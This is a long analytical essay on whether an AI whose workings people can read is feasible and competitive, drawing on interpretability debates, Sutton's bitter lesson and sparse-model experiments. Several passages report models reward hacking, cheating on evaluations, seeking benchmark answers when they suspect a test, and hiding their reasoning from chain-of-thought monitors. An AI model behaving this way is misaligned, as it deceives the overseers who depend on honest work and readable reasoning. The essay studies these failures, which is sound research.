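In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) argued that the opacity of language models has little to do with neural networks. A model trained on all human text has to represent almost everything people talk about, including things that never existed. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any other kind of model that predicted text equally well would be about as hard to interpret at first. 1a3orn also thinks that, of the known ways general intelligence can work, neural networks on ordinary computers are the easiest to study. They do their arithmetic in a fixed order, and researchers can copy every number. Brain cells fire at different times, and in some kinds of artificial hardware, just reading the strength of one connection would take a lot of work.

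One commenter agreed that easier alternatives probably don't exist but disagreed that the domain is to blame. Networks mix concepts in overlapping patterns and contain confused representations that mislead the people studying them. 1a3orn conceded that the post had made interpretability sound too easy.

The Manhattan route planners support the objection. A programmer can store the whole street network in a readable table, yet two years passed before researchers found a good map inside one of the trained planners. In this case the opacity came from how the planner stored what it had learned. But a programmer can write that table only because people have already surveyed Manhattan. No comparable table exists for most of what a language model has learned, and 1a3orn's argument is much stronger for that knowledge.

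In 2025, Byrnes replied to a tweet in which Yudkowsky had complained about billions of inscrutable numbers. Byrnes argued that either people write facts like the colour of tyres into an AGI's source code, which makes the code enormous, or the code contains a learning algorithm that finds such facts by itself. The learning algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as inscrutable. Byrnes also doubted that fewer numbers would help. An average adult knows 20,000 words, and 175,000 numbers could hardly hold everything that person knows about the world.

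Several people suggested what Yudkowsky might have had in mind. One suggestion was a learning algorithm that stores each concept in a known format and uses it for known purposes, so that its developers could understand how the system thinks even if it learned a billion concepts. Another was to separate the model of the world from the part that evaluates outcomes. The world model could then remain opaque as long as people could read the goals. But the goals would have to refer to things like humans or kindness, which only the world model would represent. If the system's concept of kindness differed slightly from ours, it might behave in ways the developers didn't intend, even if they had put the right word in the goal.

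Byrnes found an answer from computer security very helpful. People who want a secure program limit how they write it from the start, because proving an arbitrary program secure afterwards is far harder. An author can easily avoid putting a backdoor into a program, while someone who downloads it without the source code may find it very hard to rule one out. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a designed AGI even if they can't read everything in it, since they may be able to exclude certain dangers through how they build it. MIRI had made a similar comparison with secure software in 2017.

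### A short program that turns into noise

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) imagines that somebody writes a beautiful, well-commented algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth thinks that a fairly short one is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

Part of the reason is a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, a sequence of zeros and ones. This is a measure of how complex the sequence is. Now take any program p that predicts the next digit from the earlier ones. We can construct a sequence x by running p at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program p is wrong every time, so it never learns x. But to print x we need only p and a few extra instructions of some fixed length c, which means that K(x) is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn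 every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then x must be more complex than n, and therefore

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. A short learning algorithm can still produce a powerful predictor by absorbing complexity from its training data, as with language models, but the trained predictor is not short.

The theorem is about length, and a long text can be readable, as an encyclopedia is. Wyeth therefore needs another argument, based on compression. If a reader can spot a pattern in a compressed file, the compressor could have used that pattern to make the file shorter. A perfectly compressed file therefore has no patterns and looks random. To the extent that understanding the world means compressing information about it, Wyeth expects a mind with deep knowledge to look like noise from the outside.

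Wyeth concludes that elegance alone does not make an AGI safe. Safety depends on whether the system optimizes something that is safe to optimize, and a short algorithm doesn't necessarily make this easier to determine. For example, training a language model is in one sense just reducing its prediction error, but the resulting network may pursue something else. Still, Wyeth expects that a deeper understanding of intelligence would help people choose the target wisely and lead to much safer algorithms. A commenter gives the example of putting tight bounds on the probabilities a system uses, so that nobody can talk it into a foolish action by promising an enormous payoff at a tiny probability. The same commenter warns that being well understood often just means "you know how the AI will kill you", and that blocking some failures doesn't block all of them.

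### If people can read it, could they have written it?

A critic thought 1a3orn's argument came close to contradicting itself. Interpretability researchers assume that gradient descent produces something like a program in the weights and that people can recover it. If people do recover it, they will have a program that they can understand and, in principle, could have written directly.

1a3orn replied that a readable version may exist without anyone being able to find it first. Many neural networks have an exact equivalent in the form of a decision tree, which may be extremely large, but for many tasks a method that searched only among decision trees might not find it in any practical amount of time. Another participant thought this was too pessimistic, because before neural networks took over, people wrote chess programs whose rules for judging a position worked reasonably well, and they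 could have kept improving them. This participant believed that building AGI by hand would be slower than training a network, but not vastly slower, and that it would succeed mainly in a world that had abandoned neural networks. The participant was therefore defending transparent AGI as possible but late, which concedes premise 2.

The 2025 post *Research Agenda* proposes a way to build a readable model of the world. It starts from the premise that people can already examine much of their own knowledge. For example, they understand a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. The post treats this layered structure as a fact about the universe, not only about human minds.

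The plan is to compress a very large body of data into the shortest possible description, written in a language people can read, such as Python. The description can introduce a new concept if that makes it shorter overall, but the concept has to be defined in Python or in terms of concepts already defined. A giant neural network would make for a long definition, because every one of its numbers adds to the length. The author therefore hopes that the shortest description will be a chain of small, understandable steps. Reading it would be like learning a huge codebase and a new area of physics at the same time, which is hard but doesn't require solving fundamental problems first.

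Wyeth expects strong compression to produce noise, while *Research Agenda* expects it to produce something like a textbook. They disagree about whether the shortest description of the world consists of steps that a person can follow, and nobody has produced such a description on a scale that would settle the question. *Research Agenda* gives three to five years of work as an optimistic estimate and less than a decade as a realistic one, but one of the three main subproblems was still almost untouched. Its goal is also a model rather than an AGI. The model would help people get out of danger, for example by showing them how to interpret neural networks.

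If any AGI must contain a learned world model that is too big to read, nobody can meet the strict standard of explaining every number. Someone who also accepts the strict form of premise 1, that only a transparent AGI can be trusted, has to conclude that a trustworthy AGI would never arrive, rather than just arrive late. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's question held that inscrutability had always been inevitable, saw no robust way to align such systems, and supported a permanent worldwide halt. A transparent AGI remains possible under the looser standard, but its developers would have to trust a part of it that they couldn't read.

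### Trusting what nobody can read

Many researchers reject premise 1 and think that developers can align a trained system well enough without understanding all of it. An interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, argued that gradient descent is sufficient, because adjusting a network's weights is very easy, whereas a similar change to a brain would require neurosurgery. On this view, interpretability is useful but not necessary. Others would trust a new network because developers have trained many similar ones and know how they behaved.

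Their opponents accept that developers can see and change every weight, but point out that explaining why a language model gives answer A instead of B could take decades of work. MIRI's more basic objection, which it also made to gradient descent, is that a low error doesn't determine the system's goal. Tests don't determine it either, because two systems with different goals can behave identically in all the situations that testers thought of. An AGI would also face situations that nobody can simulate beforehand.

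A medical example shows how this can happen without advanced AI. Researchers trained models to recognise pneumonia in chest scans, but the models learned to tell which scans came from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which MIRI published in September, includes this case in its review of the evidence on reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method that the developers didn't intend, such as changing the test that checks the work.

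Telling a model not to cheat has had limited success. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluator METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Rogero reports that models that behave well on the standard tasks may also start to cheat again on harder ones.

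Some of Rogero's evidence also supports the other side. In 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's study, the model had written out a justification in its reasoning, where a monitor could have caught it without anyone understanding the weights. But if developers use such a monitor in training, models can learn to hide their reasoning and go on cheating. Studies also conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often.

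### What cheating rates can settle

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

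All of these are opaque learned systems, so differences in transparency can't explain the wide gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The gap probably comes from how their developers trained them. Critics of premise 1 can reasonably argue that a developer who makes an effort can get a much better-behaved model without a transparent design.

MIRI's side can reply that even the best rate is too high for a system with a lot of power. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan itself recommends aiming for very close to 0%, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent chances, a rate of 0.8% would mean a 55% probability of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992^100), and a rate of 4.1% would mean a 98% probability.

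The numbers also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released two months earlier, found a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, and 39% for the next best, Muse Spark 1.3. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists Grok at 78%. On Gray Swan's own test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, two Google models came first, although another Google model was the worst cheater, so good behaviour in one respect is weak evidence of good behaviour in others.

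A model with a low score for cheating may avoid cheating in general, or only when it suspects a test. The second possibility is a realistic worry, since Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and went looking for the answers. More tests of the same kind can't fully separate the two explanations, so some evidence about what happens inside the model would help. To get that evidence, developers would need to recognise a few things reliably, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, but they would not need to know what every part is doing. The need for such evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the one that made a transparent AGI seem necessary.

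## Why learned systems have outrun designed ones

Much of the support for premise 2, that a transparent AGI would take longer or cost more than an opaque one, comes from the history of AI. Researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge of a problem into their systems, and others have then beaten those systems with ones that contained less of it and used more computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a general rule from this record.

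### Sutton's argument

Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while an expert's time does not. Yet most researchers work as if their computing power will never grow. With fixed computing power, about the only way to improve a system is to add human knowledge of the problem, so they do, and it helps. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. According to Sutton, systems full of human knowledge use the extra computation poorly because the knowledge has complicated them. Their progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

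How long could a head start from human knowledge last? Suppose the knowledge is worth as much as multiplying the available computation by b, and that computation grows by a factor of g each year. A rival without the knowledge then catches up after t years, where

t = log b / log g

If the knowledge built into a designed system is worth a 100-fold increase in computation (an invented figure), and computation doubles every two years, the system's head start over learned ones lasts about 13 years. But developers have also been spending more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the head start lasts just over three years.

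The formula assumes that the designed system gains nothing from the extra computation. If it gained as much as its rival, it would stay ahead forever. The argument therefore depends on whether the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and Sutton's evidence that they do is historical.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Before 1997, most computer-chess researchers tried to capture what people understand about the game. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton credits the win to massive search, which means trying out moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, points out that Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. At its peak it evaluated about 200 million positions a second, using roughly 8,000 features, many of them from experts. One feature gave a rook about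 half the value of a clear path when the pawn in its way was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. This rule was critical in the second game of the match.

Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to judge positions by playing against itself, without hand-made features. This fits Sutton's thesis. But Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

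Go programmers put enormous effort into using human knowledge and the game's special features to reduce the search their programs needed. Sutton says this effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs used search effectively at scale. Those programs also used a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned by playing against themselves.

In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing. Deep learning later gave much better results with even less human knowledge,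 more computation and huge training sets.

Early vision researchers treated seeing as a search for edges, simple solids called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, which describe the pattern of light and dark around distinctive points. Modern networks learn what to look for. Sutton says their designers build in only convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and certain kinds of invariance. Nielsen thinks this understates how many image-specific ideas the best networks have used.

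Sutton chose these four cases, and Nielsen gives others in which human understanding worked better. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. Better algorithms devised by people have advanced integer factorization (splitting a whole number into its prime factors) far more than faster hardware has. Ordinary deep learning is also close to hopeless on some problems in particle physics until researchers build in the symmetries of the theory. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Most of what an AGI would need to know fits that description, including how to tell whether a colleague is annoyed.

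### Why finding is faster than explaining

Writing knowledge down takes a long time. Suppose a system needs ten million facts, and an expert can enter and check one every ten minutes (both figures are invented). One expert would need more than 900 years of full-time work. A thousand experts could finish in about a year if the facts were independent, but pieces of knowledge interact. Deep Blue's 8,000 features form about 32 million pairs, and any pair could produce a bad judgement that neither feature would produce alone.

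Gundlach and colleagues measured interactions of this kind among improvements to language models. If the separate gains had multiplied, a network with all the improvements would have needed 21.7 times less computation than an old one. It actually needed 7.9 times less.

Training avoids most of this work. Someone who set the 360 million parameters of Google's route model by hand, one every ten seconds, would need more than 500 years of full-time work and wouldn't know which values to choose. Gradient descent adjusts them all at once, so the next error measurement reflects how they interact. Developers can also spread the calculation over as many processors as they can afford, which is much easier than hiring and coordinating a thousand experts.

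A search also doesn't require anyone to know why a change helps. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. The evaluation can be a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Someone building a transparent design has to find something that works and also explain it, which may take much longer. The inventors who credited "divine benevolence" for their component could publish it without an explanation, and other developers could adopt it because it improved their results.

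*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a post by a writer pessimistic about alignment, accepts that there is plenty to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. But the writer thinks the bitter lesson suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work.

A commenter on the post thinks people often have to build a working machine before they can understand it, and gives the Wright brothers as an example. While trying to make their gliders fly better, the brothers discovered that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data. Once they had a good enough glider, they quickly solved the problem of control. If AI is similar, an opaque system would come before a transparent one even without a race, because researchers would need it to work out the theory.

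### Whether the bitter lesson covers a transparent AGI

The systems that lost in Sutton's four cases were full of human knowledge about chess, Go, speech or images, but a transparent design doesn't have to be. Deep Blue is both Sutton's first example of computation beating human knowledge and Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a transparent machine. Its engineers could make the search faster without understanding the machine any less. Chess programs became opaque when developers replaced hand-made features with learned ones.

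A method can be general, improve with computation and still be transparent. MIRI was looking for such a method when it set out to replace gradient descent. Sutton's cases provide little evidence about whether one exists for general intelligence, because none of the losing methods was an attempt at one.

Another part of Sutton's essay is a bigger threat to transparent designs. He thinks the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. A transparent AGI that learned about the world by itself would satisfy him on that point. But if it had to store everything in concepts people already use, its developers would be building in "how we think we think", and Sutton would expect its progress to level off. Developers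 might avoid this by restricting only the system's form, for instance by limiting how many connections each part can have, though this could still make it less efficient.

The bitter lesson is also about the long run, whereas premise 2 is partly about timing. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue, which had thousands of hand-made features, beat the world chess champion about twenty years before AlphaZero existed. In Go, however, the breakthrough came with search and learning. A designed AGI could therefore come first if designed systems became capable enough before their progress levelled off, but we can't tell from these examples whether they would.

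Making an AI system transparent might also make it more capable, which would offset part of the competitiveness penalty. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* suggests that the inside of a language model is probably a mess of hacks and coincidences, which makes it inefficient and error-prone. Untangling the mess would make the system easier to understand and more capable. But the paper speculates that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment, and careless developers could use those capability gains too.

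### Other routes to AGI

Sutton is critical of large language models, which many people see as a triumph of the bitter lesson. According to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he objects that they use computation inefficiently, depend on human data that can't be scaled up, have no true model of the world and can't learn continually. On this view, human text is another form of human knowledge that will eventually hold a system back. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepts some of these criticisms but thinks imitating people and learning from rewards complement each other. According to the overview of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

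Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers a talk in which Sutton presented an architecture called OaK. The agent invents its own subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one, and Sutton wants to leave the choice of subproblems entirely to the agent. MIRI had asked for nearly the opposite in 2017, when it wanted developers to know in advance how an AGI would break up a problem. If Sutton is right about language models, a transparent AGI might therefore face a different rival that is no easier to understand. Developers of a transparent AGI might have more time, though, because Sutton said that he can't yet build OaK and that AGI could take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

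Ben Goertzel, who was head of research at what is now MIRI in the early 2000s, defends a designed alternative in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He is sure that scaled-up language models won't become AGI, but thinks the hardware, software and industry trends behind them will probably lead to it by about 2029. His team is building a system called Hyperon, partly because they believe language models lack the cognitive architecture that human-level AGI needs. They also want a system more capable of doing good intentionally, and are designing it for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency.

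If Goertzel is right that language models will stall, premise 3 fails for the rivals who rely on them, and a careful designer might win the race. But he gives no measurements comparing Hyperon with language models, and language models have not stalled since he wrote. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. Hyperon also might not be transparent in the relevant sense, since a system could understand itself well without its developers understanding it.

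A commenter on Goertzel's essay, who gives language models a 1% chance of ever becoming reliable human-level AGI, complains that the money spent on them leaves other approaches seriously underfunded. Underfunding is a fair reason not to conclude too much from the alternatives' lack of results, but a transparent project would still have to overcome it.

Hybrid systems have done much better, including neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps of a mathematical proof and a conventional program checks them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a language model writes software, runs it and checks whether it passes the tests. The Decoder reports that Sutton counts both among the systems capable of true discovery, because they can both generate and evaluate ideas.

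But these hybrids don't compete with opaque frontier models. Claude Code is a frontier model with tools, so the developers of opaque systems already have the advantages of the combination. People can understand the checker, but the ideas still come from an opaque network. This may be enough for a mathematical proof, which is correct however someone found it. It is unclear how far the approach extends beyond mathematics, programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. The 2025 system that wrote what it had learned as a program made more of its knowledge readable, but the program described only one environment.

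### Progress from better algorithms

Some recent progress looks like a counterexample to the idea that learned systems won because computation became abundant. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including some that set new records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. METR also confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the largest models may have used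 more than 10^26 operations.

Sutton's complaint is about a particular kind of human insight, such as knowledge of chess or of the vocal tract, so the fact that better algorithms come from research doesn't contradict it. Gundlach and colleagues traced a 3,360-fold saving in computation by 2023 to specific changes in language models, compared with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data for another 3.7. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and by this measure the two changes made up 88% of the total.

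Both changes help developers get more out of computation, as Sutton recommends, and neither added facts about grammar or the world. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The factor of 352 is less certain because it comes from experiments on small networks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that such estimates extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude.

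Kaplan's comparisons of individual models also fit Sutton's view. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Learning is one of the two ways of using computation that Sutton recommends.

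The role of data is harder to fit into Sutton's account. Epoch AI thinks that better data probably explains much of the recent improvement, including gains made without much growth in training computation. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. They filter their training text, choose the mix and add synthetic data generated by other models. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are wrong, human knowledge and judgement still give developers an advantage, through the training material. This doesn't make the systems more transparent, because what a network learns from the data is still stored in weights that nobody designed.

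The history of algorithms gives designers of transparent systems some reason for hope. If one change of architecture could save so much computation, another might make a readable system competitive. But a small group could have trouble recognising it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of an algorithm that improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might make small systems worse and large ones better. Researchers who could run only small experiments might therefore abandon a good transparent method too early, or pursue one that seems efficient enough in a small model but falls further behind its opaque rivals as they grow.

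## What transparency costs in models built for it

A few teams have trained language models to be readable from the start and compared them with ordinary networks. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on the penalty factor, k.

The obvious way to measure k is to train a transparent model and an ordinary one until they predict text equally well, then divide the transparent model's computation by the ordinary model's. Some researchers instead give both models the same computation and compare how well they do. This shows whether there is a penalty, but calculating k from it also requires knowing how quickly ordinary models get worse with less computation.

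In 2022, researchers at Anthropic made an early attempt to build more transparent language models by changing the activation function, which sets how strongly each neuron responds. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit, lets a few neurons in each layer respond strongly and suppresses the rest. More of the neurons then responded to something people could name, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But the researchers also found signs that the change had made some features easier to read by making others even harder to find.

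### Forcing weights to zero

A neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others and often helps represent many unrelated concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to prevent this in small models by forcing most of their weights to zero, which removes most of the connections.

The models have an old design, similar to GPT-2's, and learned to predict Python code that other OpenAI models had written. About 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the training data came from especially simple and repetitive code, and 25 billion from more varied code. After every training step, the software sets all but the largest weights in each table of weights to zero. It starts with a full network and keeps fewer weights as the first half of training proceeds. In the sparsest models, about one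 weight in a thousand is nonzero.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task well while everything else stayed frozen at its average activity. They call this part a circuit. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

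One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. At the end of the quoted text, a later part of the network finds where the first neuron was active, copies the second neuron's value from there, and uses it to select the closing mark.

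The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. In another task, the model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit for this detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list sits inside another. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

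But Gao and colleagues report that sparse models, which are built to be transparent, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. An answer that costs ten cents from an ordinary model would cost between $10 and $100 from a sparse one. The researchers hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which was OpenAI's leading model in 2020 and took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. With the same training methods, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Better algorithms since 2020 would reduce this, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

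Part of the penalty comes from the chips. Modern AI processors are fast because they multiply large, full tables of numbers, but most of the weights in a sparse model are zero. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on full tables, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Software that skips the zeros has to use those other circuits, which are about 16 times slower. If it uses the fast circuits instead, 99.9% of its multiplications are by zero when only one weight in a thousand is left. Special chips would help, but according to Gao and colleagues, sparse models could never fully catch up because the chips would need so much wiring to connect any number to any other.

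The training method also adds to the compute required. Many neurons end up doing nothing, and the software still calculates a gradient for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero. The factor of 100 to 1,000 is therefore due partly to the chips and training methods of 2025 and partly to making the models readable. Even so, the researchers think that models like these will probably never match the abilities of frontier models.

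It is unclear how the results change with size. Widening a model without changing the number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. Training on more data improved its predictions but usually made its circuits larger. It was also hard to keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary story-writing models, and an ordinary network with 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the ordinary models. This comes closer to the strict standard that Yudkowsky and Soares took from Deep Blue. But one weight can do different things in many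 circuits, so a list of explained weights doesn't yet explain what the model does.

### Naming the concepts behind each word

The company Guide Labs restricts its models much less and reports a much smaller penalty. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) first built a library of concepts, because no existing one was large enough. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. The models learned to recognise the concepts while learning to predict text.

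The concepts come in at the last step. An ordinary language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates a score for every possible word from it. In the Guide Labs models, an extra module first rewrites this list as a sum:

h = n + u + r

Here n comes from concepts that have names, u comes from further concepts that the model found by itself and nobody has named, and r is what remains. The score for a word y is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights W_y, so it splits into three parts in the same way:

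score(y) = W_y · n + W_y · u + W_y · r

Developers can therefore calculate how much each named concept added to a word's score. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its share of n, without retraining the model.

To measure how the module affects performance as models scale, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. One kind predicts the next word, and the other, a diffusion model, fills in masked words. The researchers concluded that the module causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

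It is hard to turn this into a value of k. The researchers described each model's best achievable error L as a function of computation C:

L = a · C^(−α)

For ordinary next-word predictors, α was 0.060. Because this exponent is so small, a slight difference in error can correspond to a large difference in computation. A model whose error is 10% higher than that of an ordinary model with the same computation is only as good as an ordinary model given about a fifth as much.

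With the concept module, α rose to 0.070, meaning that the error fell faster as computation grew. Madsen and colleagues explain that the curve looks too steep because the concept library has a fixed size, which handicaps the smallest models. The library makes up about 89% of the weights in those models but only about 4% in a model with 8 billion. Taken literally, the curve would make k shrink by more than a quarter with every tenfold increase in computation, until the readable models overtook the ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. The curves give no sign that the penalty grows with scale, but they don't show how large it is.

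The largest model, Steerling-8B, gives a rough upper limit on k. On average, its benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. If k were 100, Steerling-8B would only match an ordinary model trained with 200 to 1,600 times less computation than those models, and such a model would be very unlikely to score so close to them. The penalty is probably a single-digit factor and may be close to 1, but the comparison can't settle this because the other models also differed in their training data and methods.

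But the module makes only the last step readable. If the model recommends a medicine, its developers may see that the concepts "dosage" and "pregnancy" contributed to the answer. They can't see how the rest of the network, which is as opaque as any other, produced those concepts. The researchers measure interpretability partly by the share of a prediction that passes through the concept module, which includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones. A model could therefore score high while relying mostly on concepts that nobody has identified.

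Guide Labs' models therefore fail both the strict standard of transparency and Yudkowsky's looser one, because the part nobody can read determines almost everything the model does. In these two projects, the more readable models were far more expensive.

### Data on which readable models lose little

For some kinds of data, an interpretable model may be as accurate as an opaque one. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She disputed the common assumption that this means giving up accuracy. When the data are structured and have meaningful features, she wrote, complicated models often do hardly any better than simple ones. A table of patients' ages, blood pressure and earlier illnesses is data of this kind.

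Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. Some American courts estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again using COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues had an algorithm search for the best short list of rules for the same task. The resulting list is a few lines long and uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences, yet it predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

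Rudin also had a general reason to expect such results. Many models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. People who understand a model can also notice and correct errors in the data, which may make the finished system more accurate than an opaque one.

The claim is much weaker for pictures, sound and ordinary text. A single pixel provides almost no information about whether a picture shows a dog, so a model has to construct useful features itself, and neural networks are far better at this than lists of rules. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show similar parts of known pictures to explain a decision, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But these classifiers still use a neural network to determine which parts count as similar.

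An AGI would have to work mostly with this second kind of data. Rudin's results are a good reason to use readable models for decisions about loans or bail, and they show that premise 2 doesn't hold for every task. But they give little reason to expect that an AGI could be readable without losing performance.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Leading models now reason in words before they answer, which gives developers partial transparency without changing the network. A second model, the monitor, checks this written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has used the term "monitorability tax" in two ways to describe what developers give up to keep this reasoning informative.

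The first is a restriction on training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a little training against the monitor can make a model both more capable and better behaved. But models can learn to hide their reasoning from the monitor, so developers may have to leave the reasoning alone and forgo this improvement. Guan, Wang and colleagues show in *Monitoring Monitorability* how badly training can damage the reasoning. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, the reasoning became drastically shorter and eventually consisted of filler words such as "Weasel".

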